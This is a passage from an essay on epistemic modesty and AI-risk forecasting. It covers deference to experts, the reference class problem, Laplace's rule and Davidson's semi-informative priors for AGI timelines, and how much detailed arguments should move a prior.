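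People who argue about AI catastrophe are often in Ann and Beth's position. They disagree about whether machines will have goals of their own, how quickly machines will improve and whether anyone could switch them off. By Elga's reasoning, neither side has to treat the other as peers. He still thinks that everyone should listen to their opponents' arguments and that most people should defer more than they do. This exception applies only to people who already have views on the linked questions. A newcomer to the AI debate is more like Oliver, and has no such reason to favour one camp.

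### Can a modest person believe in modesty?

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so anyone who does believe it should become less sure of it. Full deference has the same problem, and Lewis concedes that views like his are in the minority both among epistemologists and among his more intelligent friends.

He replies that his opponents may be defending a right to stick to one's opinion, when the question is what makes opinions accurate. He also thinks that many other theories have problems when applied to themselves. He settles for an exemption, "Be modest, save for meta-epistemic norms about modesty itself", and admits that it is inelegant.

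Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds this exemption hard to justify, because philosophers reach their theories of rational belief by the same sort of thinking that leads them into error elsewhere. He thinks no exemption is needed. His example is Modini, a student who takes her own fallibility into account. More advanced students insist to her that a rational person ignores such doubts and trusts their own mind. She defers to them and concludes that her modest way of forming beliefs is probably irrational, but she keeps using it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and many think it can never be rational.

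Christensen disagrees. If you do a sum at high altitude and learn that people with so little oxygen get such sums right only a sixth of the time, you have evidence that your thinking was probably irrational. You also have evidence that your answer is probably wrong, so you should doubt it. Modini has learned only that her beliefs fail the advanced students' test for rationality, which has no bearing on whether they are true. Dorst (2019) goes further in *Modest epistemology*, arguing that akrasia can be rational whenever it is rational to be unsure whether one is thinking rationally.

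If Christensen is right, a person can defer to experts while being unsure about deferring, so the objection doesn't rule out deference. Finding the right people to defer to about AI is a harder problem.

### Who are the experts?

Lewis takes an example from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than any in use are coming. Lewis imagines that explosives experts would generally have said no, while the Manhattan Project physicists, who were building the atomic bomb, would have said yes. He suggests asking whether the question is really about physics, and whether any explosives experts changed their minds after talking to the physicists. One could also look for a third party that had heard both sides, such as the American and German governments, which acted as if the physicists were right. These suggestions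 are sensible, but an outsider at the time could have followed few of them because the project was secret.

At least five groups could claim to be the experts on AI. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work and which problems have been hard to solve. But they have shown skill at producing AI research, which is different from skill at predicting where it will lead. Many also work on one narrow problem and have had little reason to study arguments about catastrophe.

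Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have usually thought about those arguments for longer than anyone else. But someone who thought the danger negligible would probably have chosen a different job. Their opinions may also not be very independent, since many of them belong to the effective altruist and rationalist communities, which Lewis accuses of "fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders. If he is right, a hundred of their opinions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

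Economists can say more about what would happen after capable AI exists, since they have studied how long factories took to reorganise around electricity. They also have less reason than alignment researchers or company staff to want AI to be important. But their data come from a world in which no machine could do every job, and a model that fits those data may be built on the assumption that people will always have work that machines can't do.

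Superforecasters are the only one of these groups selected for accuracy. Their record comes from questions that have already been settled, so it is unclear how far it applies to forecasts about the end of the century, or about human extinction, after which nobody could check the forecast. They may also know little about AI beyond what they read to make their forecasts.

The staff of AI companies see models that nobody outside has used, much as the Manhattan Project physicists saw data that explosives experts lacked. However, many of them own shares that will be worth more if investors believe AI is about to transform the economy. Their incentives are mixed when they forecast catastrophe, because a company has reason to play down the dangers of its product, but talk of danger can also make the product sound powerful.

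These groups also draw on each other's work. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Treating the views of Anthropic's staff, METR and Lifland's group as three independent opinions therefore counts some of the same evidence three times.

*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* describes Englander's attempt to be modest about the risks of AI while studying them for a doctorate. He distrusted his own view because better-informed people disagreed with him and because it kept changing with whatever he had last read. But he couldn't decide whether to trust safety researchers, AI researchers in general or clever people from related fields instead, and he found that many of the critics had plainly not considered the arguments they were attacking. He ended up with a 5 to 95% chance of human-level AI within 10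 to 40 years, and a 0.1 to 95% chance of permanent catastrophe if it came. Multiplying these ranges puts the chance of both happening between 1 in 20,000 and about 90%.

Such a range is an honest report of confusion, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. To get a single credence, Englander would have to weight the experts. If he trusted those who put the risk at 0.1% and those who put it at 95% equally, his credence in catastrophe given human-level AI would be about 48%. If he trusted the optimists nine times as much, it would still be nearly 10%. The choice of weights changes the answer fivefold, and he can't get the weights by polling the experts.

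Englander says he would listen to someone with clear expertise who had seriously considered the opposing case, especially if that person disagreed with their close associates. A colleague of Yudkowsky's who agrees with him would carry little weight. Englander also looks for concessions, and he noticed that many sceptics about AI risk accept much of what the worried people say. This is a good test because a group's biases can't easily explain why its members concede a point to their opponents.

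Another approach, which Drexler suggested to Lewis, is to decide for oneself how the parts of a problem fit together and defer to experts on each part. For example, astronomers and early rocket engineers agreed about the acceleration that space travel required, but only the engineers knew whether a rocket could produce it. For AI, one might ask machine learning researchers and company staff what machines will be able to do, economists how fast businesses would adopt them, and alignment researchers whether people could control them.

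This is probably the best use of expert opinion, since each group answers the question it knows most about. But somebody still has to decide which group to ask about each part and how the parts fit together. Lewis concedes that such choices begin to resemble the inside view and leave room for fudging. In practice, full deference about AI still requires much of the personal judgement it was supposed to replace.

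Expert opinion can also be out of date. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain because she doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%. Someone who reads a survey of AI experts from before a major advance should likewise ask what those experts would say now.

### Deferring about things that have never happened

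Full deference, unlike strong modesty, doesn't rule out unprecedented events. In 1943 no atomic bomb had yet exploded, so a strongly modest person would have given the bomb no chance of working. If the physicists had been 90% sure of success and the explosives experts had given it 1%, a deferential person who gave the physicists only a quarter of the weight would have put the chance at about 23%. Lewis gives some chance even to claims whose believers he thinks are badly mistaken. When Shulman pressed him for figures, he gave cold fusion about 1 in 100,000 and extrasensory perception about 1 in a million.

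The same rule applies to people who doubt that AI is dangerous. A doubter who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million, and who defers to the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, must raise their estimate by a factor of 3,800. Someone at 50% who deferred to the same forecasters would have to lower their estimate to 0.38%.

A doubter who points out that people have always predicted the end of the world needs some reason to think that experts on AI have given those failed prophecies too little weight. The experts have surely heard of them. Lewis answers this kind of objection well with the example of a student who has taken one economics class and thinks that a simple argument settles the case against the minimum wage, when economists know that argument and still disagree.

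### Two credences

If everybody defers, they may end up deferring to each other. Lewis supposes that Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages all three figures and gets 60%. Their original opinions average only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because Beatrice's 60% was already half based on Adam's opinion.

Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences. Charlie can say that the chance is 40% "by my lights" and 53% "all things considered". He should usually tell others the 40%, so that they can average it without counting anyone's opinion twice, and use the 53% for his own decisions. An alignment researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 50% by their own lights and 10% all things considered. If a forecaster says only "10%", listeners have to guess which credence it is.

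In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust gives another reason for keeping one's own view. He imagines a jury of 99 people. If each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 98 of them copy the other one, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Each juror should trust the jury more than themselves, but only because its members judge separately.

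Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in his research but thinks that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy that most economists favour. But Lewis suspects that many people couldn't spend their lives on an unpopular idea while believing it is probably a dead end, and that the best researchers may have to be overconfident.

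## How does a reference class become a probability?

To forecast something that has never happened, many experts start with how often similar things have happened. Kahneman could do this easily because Seymour Fox remembered how other curriculum teams had fared. For a machine that can do almost any mental work a person can, forecasters first have to decide what counts as similar, and the resulting record may contain no successes.

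### One man, several survival rates

The Victorian logician John Venn gave an example of the reference class problem. Suppose we want to know the chance that an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis will live to sixty-one, and that 70% of Englishmen of fifty live that long, but only 20% of people of that age with tuberculosis do. The man belongs to both classes, and both figures are correct. We could use the narrower class of Englishmen with tuberculosis, but he also has an occupation, a home town and a family history. If we keep narrowing the class, it will eventually contain only him, and we will have no record from which to calculate a probability.

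Many philosophers have thought that the reference class problem affects only theories that define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the rival theories, including those that define probability as a degree of belief. He thinks the versions of these theories that avoid the problem do so by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. For example, an Englishman with tuberculosis has one chance of survival given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is *the* chance. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which number to use.

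An insurer can partly get around the reference class problem because it has thousands of customers and can test which ways of sorting them best predict deaths. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although no purely statistical tool can solve it for an individual case. The arrival of human-level AI is an individual case, so nobody can test the reference classes proposed for it by counting how often each one gave the right answer.

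### Reference class tennis

In 2010 taw classed belief in the singularity with every other belief in the coming of a new world, and got a success rate of 0%. Robin Hanson had compared the singularity with earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy, and thought that another jump was roughly due. Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. Neither side can win, because the event belongs to both classes.

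Yudkowsky's way out was to stop playing and reason about causes instead. Hanson thought that a short and uneven record was still worth using.

Taw and Hanson were also answering different questions. Taw counted prophecies, while Hanson counted changes in the world. Farming and industry transformed human life without needing a prophet to announce them, so they are in Hanson's class but not in taw's. If people predict new worlds all the time, whether or not one is coming, another prediction shouldn't raise your estimate of how often such changes happen, but it's no reason to lower that estimate to zero either.

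Forecasters also use the phrase "outside view" for methods that involve no reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) lists what he had heard people call the outside view, based on his memory of hundreds of conversations. Some people used reference classes. Others extended a trend, averaged several methods, corrected for a suspected bias, deferred to a large group, or reported a hunch that the event was improbable. Some just meant that the idea sounded like science fiction. His list for the "inside view" is equally mixed and includes deferring to a few trusted people. Ajeya Cotra's model for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive is on both lists.

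Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods is sometimes appropriate, but he objects that people use psychologists' good evidence for reference class forecasting to lend credibility to the others. For example, someone who says, "There is a bias towards early dates, so on the outside view I'll add ten years," has chosen both the bias and the ten years by intuition. Following a correction from Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies. A reference class needs a decent number of cases that closely resemble the new one, whereas an analogy can rest on one or two loose resemblances. He recommends that people stop using the phrases "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using.

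Some later reviewers of Kokotajlo's post disagreed. One found the distinction useful and thought asking people what they meant was enough. Another argued that the old names suit the two lists quite well, because the methods on the first are for finding patterns and those on the second are for finding mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. The milder advice seems sufficient, as long as people do ask. Hanson's comparison with earlier jumps in growth, for instance, has so few cases that it is closer to an analogy.

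### A number for something that has never happened

The most obvious way to turn a record into a probability is to divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. If there have been no successes, this gives zero, which is the strongly modest answer. If every attempt has succeeded, it gives one, so someone who has seen three sunrises in three days would be certain that the sun will rise tomorrow.

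The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the sunrise to introduce a better method. Treat each day, or each year of research, as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so by Bayes' rule, the weight on each value of p after n failures is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

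∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession for an unbroken run of failures. You get the same answer if you add two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, and then divide successes by total trials. After three sunrises in a row, the rule gives a 4/5 chance that the sun will rise again.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applies this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, and the rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in 2027.

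Before any failures, though, the rule gives a chance of 1/2. So the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves an even chance of building AGI in the first year, and a 91% chance of building it within ten. Davidson thinks this is far too high, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If each lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%, and if each lasts two years, it falls to 83%. Davidson compares using the rule to expecting a building that has stood for a month to last about another month, which ignores our knowledge that most buildings last longer.

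To put it back in, replace the even chance for the first trial with 1/N, where a larger N means that the project looked harder at the start. This amounts to imagining one success and N − 1 failures before the real trials begin. After n real failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n). The chance that the next m trials all fail is then

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

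Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

For ten years from the end of 2026, n is 70 and m is 10. Laplace's rule, the case where N = 2, gives 10/81, or 12.3%.

| N | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the ten years after 2026, if 70 years have failed |
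|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.9% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

No number of failures would reduce any of these figures to zero. A figure could be zero only if you had been certain in 1956 that AGI was impossible.

The figures also vary a great deal, although everyone in the table has seen the same 70 failures. Those failures cut the optimist's estimate by a factor of seven but the N = 300 forecaster's by less than a fifth, because someone who always expected the work to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure. So a critic who thinks the chance is below 1% can't justify that figure just by pointing out how long people have been trying, which only determines n. The critic also has to argue for an N of about a thousand. In this formula, N − 1 is the number of years within which you would have given success a 50% chance when the work began,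 so N = 1,000 means you would have expected AGI to take about a millennium.

Some people would start the count much earlier, since humans have always tried to reduce their work. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a failed trial, and N = 100, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is only 0.2%. But this assumes that AGI was as likely to be built in a Bronze Age year as in a year with computers. Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the years before 1956 together counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years. That raised the chance to 4 to 5%, compared with 8.9% when he started the count in 1956.

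### How Davidson chose N

In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether AGI existed yet. This person would know nothing about what AI systems could do, so they would have to get N from other kinds of project.

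He used four reference classes. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, so his cautious estimate of the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance within a century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50.

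A second class, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, tempers that optimism. Davidson supposes that ten of them could transform the world. If each had a high chance of success, several would arrive every decade, and he doesn't expect that. The third class is past developments that transformed work and society, and he assumes there have been two. The last is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class has the best data, but Davidson trusts it least, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

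The right-hand column below applies the formula to each estimate.

| Reference class | First-year chance, 1/N | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies in development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
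| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

Davidson combined the classes by judgement. He chose a range of 100 to 1,000 for N, with a best guess of 300, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He calls all the arguments behind them fairly weak. With N = 300, he got a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Counting effort instead of years

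Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, because two thousand people working for a year are more likely to build something than two people are. Davidson's second method instead counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as a trial. This gives the same answer as counting years if the field grows at the usual rate for research, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year.

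At that speed, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as he had assumed. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 contain about 159 trials, and the next 16 years contain about 40. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. This is only about double the earlier estimate, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

His third method counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. He needed an exchange rate between research and computing power for this. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and the total amount of research roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treated one doubling of research as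 equivalent to five doublings of computing power.

Between 1956 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest training run doubled about 59 times, counting from what one dollar could buy in 1956. At his exchange rate, this equals about 190 years of research growing at the usual pace. The period from 2020 to 2036 would add about 37 such years if the largest training run then cost $100 million, or about 69 if it cost $100 billion. With N = 300, the chances by 2036 are about 7% and 12%.

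He raised his central figure for this method to 15% after adding some comparisons with biology, which he admits are speculative. One comparison is based on the assumption that AGI will need at least as much computing as a human brain does in two weeks. AI systems passed that level only recently, so on that assumption the decades of failure before then are no evidence that AGI is hard.

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI will never be built. His central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. For 2100 it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

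### Objections and later figures

Davidson's academic reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Another was the time between the first idea for a technology and a working version, such as the gap between the Greeks' dreams of flight and the Wright brothers. They also proposed hard business problems, the gradual automation of jobs, and economic growth. Davidson wasn't sure what N these would give. His report therefore doesn't settle the dispute over reference classes, but its method requires people who propose a new class to say how much it would change the answer.

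Hanson, one of the reviewers, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions. This is a fair worry about a report with four main inputs and a dozen appendices. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the model with diagrams, helps by identifying the choice of classes and the upward adjustments for research and computing power as the inputs that matter most.

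A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" of building AGI, let alone give it a probability that affects all later trials. Researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 did not make one clear attempt at AGI, but N can also stand for the time by which you would have expected an even chance of success, and people can have a sensible opinion about that. The assumption that every year has the same chance is unrealistic too. Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, choosing its inputs so that both versions gave the same chance of AGI within 100 years. Its yearly chance was much lower at first, but after about 50 years the two versions agreed to within a factor of two.

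In a comment on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, another reader defended Laplace's rule. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance for the next eight years, which is within Davidson's range. The reader also suspected Davidson of double counting. Perhaps we call AGI "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of work have failed to produce it, in which case a large N already accounts for those failures and the formula counts them again.

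Davidson answered that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 as well, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he admitted that hindsight might have influenced his range for N, which would make the range too conservative. He also pointed out that Laplace's rule does badly if you allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible. A similar example in his report gives this possibility a weight of 20% in 1956. If N = 100 assuming AGI is possible, 64 years of failure raise that weight to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. N = 10 is a more optimistic assumption in 1956, but it makes the failures much more surprising. They raise the weight on AGI being impossible to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is slightly lower, at 5.9%.

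A single figure such as 8% also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. You might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin you have tossed a thousand times and to one you have never seen, but you should be much more willing to change your mind about the second. Some decision theorists would therefore keep the whole range from 1% to 18%, work out the most they could regret each action if any estimate in that range were correct, and choose the action for which that regret is smallest. Someone who would bitterly regret being unprepared for AGI might then prepare for it even if the average estimate didn't justify doing so.

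Davidson's 8% is out of date by his own method, because it assumed only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025, mostly because less time would be left before 2036. On the calendar-year method with N = 300, six more years without AGI lower the chance for any one year only from 1/364 to 1/370. The 4.6% also relies on his 2021 guesses about the growth of research and spending, including a central guess that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. An estimate made with his method today should use current figures.

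Davidson's later work gave earlier dates. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Cotra's model put the median arrival of transformative AI about 30 years away, that Davidson's priors implied a much longer wait than Cotra's model, and that his Open Philanthropy report on a "compute-centric" takeoff implied a much shorter one. That report models how AI development works, which the person isolated since 1956 is not allowed to consider, so it is better to treat it as new evidence to combine with the prior than as a correction to it.

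### Choosing and mixing classes

A forecaster should define exactly what would count as success before choosing a class. AI that can do most mental work is easier to build than AI that can do virtually all of it as cheaply as a person. Davidson admits that his choices of N are too rough to reflect a difference like this, so a forecaster who leaves the goal vague can end up using the same prior for two quite different events.

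A reference class should have a membership rule that a stranger could apply and that doesn't depend on how the cases turned out. Otherwise people will remember successes like the moon landing and forget failures like perpetual motion machines, or the other way round. Such a rule also makes reference class tennis harder, because neither side can quietly drop a case that hurts its argument.

Using several classes is usually best, with more weight on those that resemble the new case and have good data. Resemblance and good data often conflict, as Davidson found with the mathematical conjectures. Mixing classes also limits the error from a bad choice. If a class has a quarter of the weight, changing its estimate from 0% to 12% raises the combined probability by only three percentage points.

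The weights on the reference classes should change as the record grows. Suppose that in 1956 you gave equal weight to a class with N = 10 and a class with N = 300. The first implied an 11% chance of getting through 70 years without AGI, and the second implied 81%. By Bayes' rule, the weights are now about 12% and 88%, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 3.7%. Keeping equal weights would give 6.9%, because half the weight would still be on a class that fits the record poorly.

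Another check is to apply the same reasoning to other goals. If the argument for N = 50 works equally well for mind reading, immortality and a dozen other projects, it implies many breakthroughs that nobody expects. Davidson suggests a historical test of whether this method would have given well-calibrated forecasts for the technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter most. He hadn't run the test when he published, and we would learn more from it than from further argument about which class is best.

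It helps to give the answer for several values of N, to show how much it depends on that choice. If we count calendar years and use Davidson's range of 100 to 1,000 for N, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is between 0.9% and 5.6%. For N = 300, counting research instead of years raises the chance from 2.6% to about 5% if research keeps growing at 11% a year.

This method is most useful when nobody can tell how much work remains. Davidson notes that it would be silly to use it to forecast the release date of a new iPhone that Apple has already announced. If we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, those measurements may deserve much more weight than the number of years it has gone without success.

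## How far should an argument about the particular case move the prior?

Davidson's method deliberately ignores nearly everything people know about how AI works. Suppose this method, or some mix of reference classes, gives you a 5% credence that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Then you read a detailed argument that it almost certainly will, and you can't find a mistake. A strongly modest reader would stay at 5%, while a moderately modest reader should raise their credence, though it isn't obvious by how much.

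### The chance that the argument is wrong

One method is to mix the argument's conclusion with the prior, according to how likely the argument is to be sound. Suppose that the argument, if sound, makes the probability 95%, and that you would go back to 5% if it turned out to be unsound. Then

credence = (chance it is sound × 95%) + (chance it is unsound × 5%)

A 20% chance of soundness gives 23%, a 50% chance gives 50%, and an 80% chance gives 77%.

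In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same formula to criticise calculations that make a disaster look almost impossible. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, your credence should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

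One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. It had treated the Earth's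 survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their own estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake did no harm.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument tends to raise an estimate close to zero, because almost any other value is higher, and to lower an estimate close to 100%. This counts against both a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of AI catastrophe and a critic who puts the chance at one in a million. If the critic's argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the critic's credence should be about 1 in 2,000.

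A second argument helps if it could still be sound when the first fails. If two independent arguments support the 95% figure and each has a 50% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 25%, and your credence rises from 50% with one argument to about 73% with both. It rises less if the arguments share an assumption, because both fail if that assumption is false.

The mixing method can go badly wrong, though, if you judge an argument sound just because you can't find a mistake in it. The table shows the resulting credence for three priors.

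| Chance the argument is sound | Prior of one in a million | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 23% | 59% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 76% | 77% | 86% |

The chance that an argument is sound has to depend on the prior for its conclusion, because an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain a hidden error than an equally polished argument for a probable one. People easily forget this, since the two arguments look the same on the page. If the chance of soundness were held fixed, cutting the prior from 5% to one in a million would hardly change the answer, and anyone with a polished argument could talk you into anything.

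### Arguments that would turn up anyway

The second method avoids this mistake because it multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, as Bayes' rule requires. But the ratio is hard to choose. Suppose the facts in the argument seem 50 times as probable if transformative AI is near as they would be otherwise. Taken at face value, that ratio raises a 5% prior to 72%.

People who argue that transformative AI is near choose and arrange their facts to persuade, so what you have observed is that somebody produced a convincing argument. If clever people would produce an equally convincing one in a fifth of the possible worlds where transformative AI is not near, the probability of meeting such an argument when the claim is false is 1/5. When the claim is true, the probability is at most 1. The argument can therefore count for at most 5 to 1, however strong it looks, which would raise a prior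 of 5% to about 21%. If such arguments would appear in only half of the worlds where the claim is true, the ratio is 2.5 to 1 and the same prior rises to about 12%. With a prior of one in a million, even the full 5 to 1 raises your credence to only about five in a million.

The same limit applies to several arguments taken together. Ten independent arguments that each favour a claim by 5 to 1 would together favour it by almost ten million to one. But if a single community wrote all ten, and would have had a one in five chance of writing them all if the claim were false, together they still favour it by only 5 to 1.

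The two methods allow for the same doubt, so using both counts it twice. For example, someone who discounts the argument to 21% and then averages that with the prior gets 13%. Comparing the methods is still a useful way to check whether a reader's opinions are consistent. To get 21% by mixing alone, you would have to give the argument about an 18% chance of being sound. A reader who is 80% sure that an argument is sound, but also thinks people often make equally good cases for false claims of this kind, has reason to reconsider one of those opinions.

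If your 5% is the success rate of claims that clever people had argued for well, the prior already includes the fact that such an argument exists, and updating on that fact again would also count the same thing twice. Only something that sets this argument apart from the others should move you further.

### Where the discount comes from

The figure of a fifth is a guess, because nobody can look up how often false claims attract good arguments. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks people who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe have discounted too little. He gave several reasons in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023).

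One reason for caution is that the arguments about AI risk depend on who chooses to work on them. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no comparable group has spent as long on the case against. One forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists greatly outnumber full-time critics, so they have an answer to every common objection and feel that they are winning. Somebody who hears about AI risk and thinks it is nonsense will usually work on something else. If that person had to spend several years on their objections, the objections might become much better.

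The forecaster conceded that the side with more arguments can still be right. Defenders of evolution, for example, have also compiled long lists of replies to creationists. He thought it more informative to ask whether people move towards a claim as they learn more about the subject.

Sempere also distrusts the way communities filter people. He has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and he suspects that social pressure is partly responsible. He took part in a rationality camp for young people and came to think that separating them from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas were true. He says this is a personal reason that may not apply to others, and an instructor told him the camp had since tried to fix the problem. Still, it bears on the likelihood ratio, because if a month among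 believers would persuade most visitors of almost anything, being persuaded there is only weak evidence that the belief is true.

Sempere's third worry is about long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts. His example is a tax on land value. In theory, the tax can't distort landowners' decisions, because the value of a site doesn't depend on anything its owner does. But somebody has to measure that value, and the measuring may introduce distortions. Much early thinking about dangerous AI likewise imagined idealised reasoners, or more powerful versions of Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules. He isn't sure which of those concerns carry over to systems that learn from data.

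If an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely to hold given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%. Nate Soares of MIRI objects that splitting an outcome into required steps biases the answer downwards, because catastrophe might arrive by many routes and a list of steps describes only one. Sempere thinks this may be partly right, but he resents the expectation that he simply accept it, and would give some weight to both possibilities. That seems sensible. The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular list than in general, because you can ask whether the outcome could still happen if a given step failed.

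After all this discounting, he still puts the chance of AI catastrophe at around 10%, and gives about 40% to advanced power-seeking AI becoming feasible and affordable by 2070. He thinks that 70 or 80% for a catastrophe within our lifetimes is probably just wrong. He admits that he may be rationalising a feeling of unease, that he is mostly arguing against views he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, and that he may have left himself unable to learn from anyone else's arguments. The last problem is serious because a moderate forecaster who treats every new argument only as more proof of selection always assigns a likelihood ratio of one, and so has become strongly modest without noticing.

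### Should a theory have to predict something first?

The obvious way to escape the discount is to predict something that nobody else expects, because it is much harder to select facts that haven't happened yet than to select arguments after the facts are in. If the argument has taken you to 21%, and its author then makes a correct forecast that was four times as probable if the argument was right as if it was wrong, your credence rises to 51%.

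On 14 September 2021, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in writing about whether this kind of evidence is necessary. Ngo, an AI researcher, shares many of Yudkowsky's worries but is much less sure of them. Yudkowsky's pessimism relies partly on expected utility theory, which describes an agent that decides what to do by weighing each outcome by its value to the agent and its probability. He thinks an AI able to solve many new kinds of problem will end up working roughly like this. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had produced.

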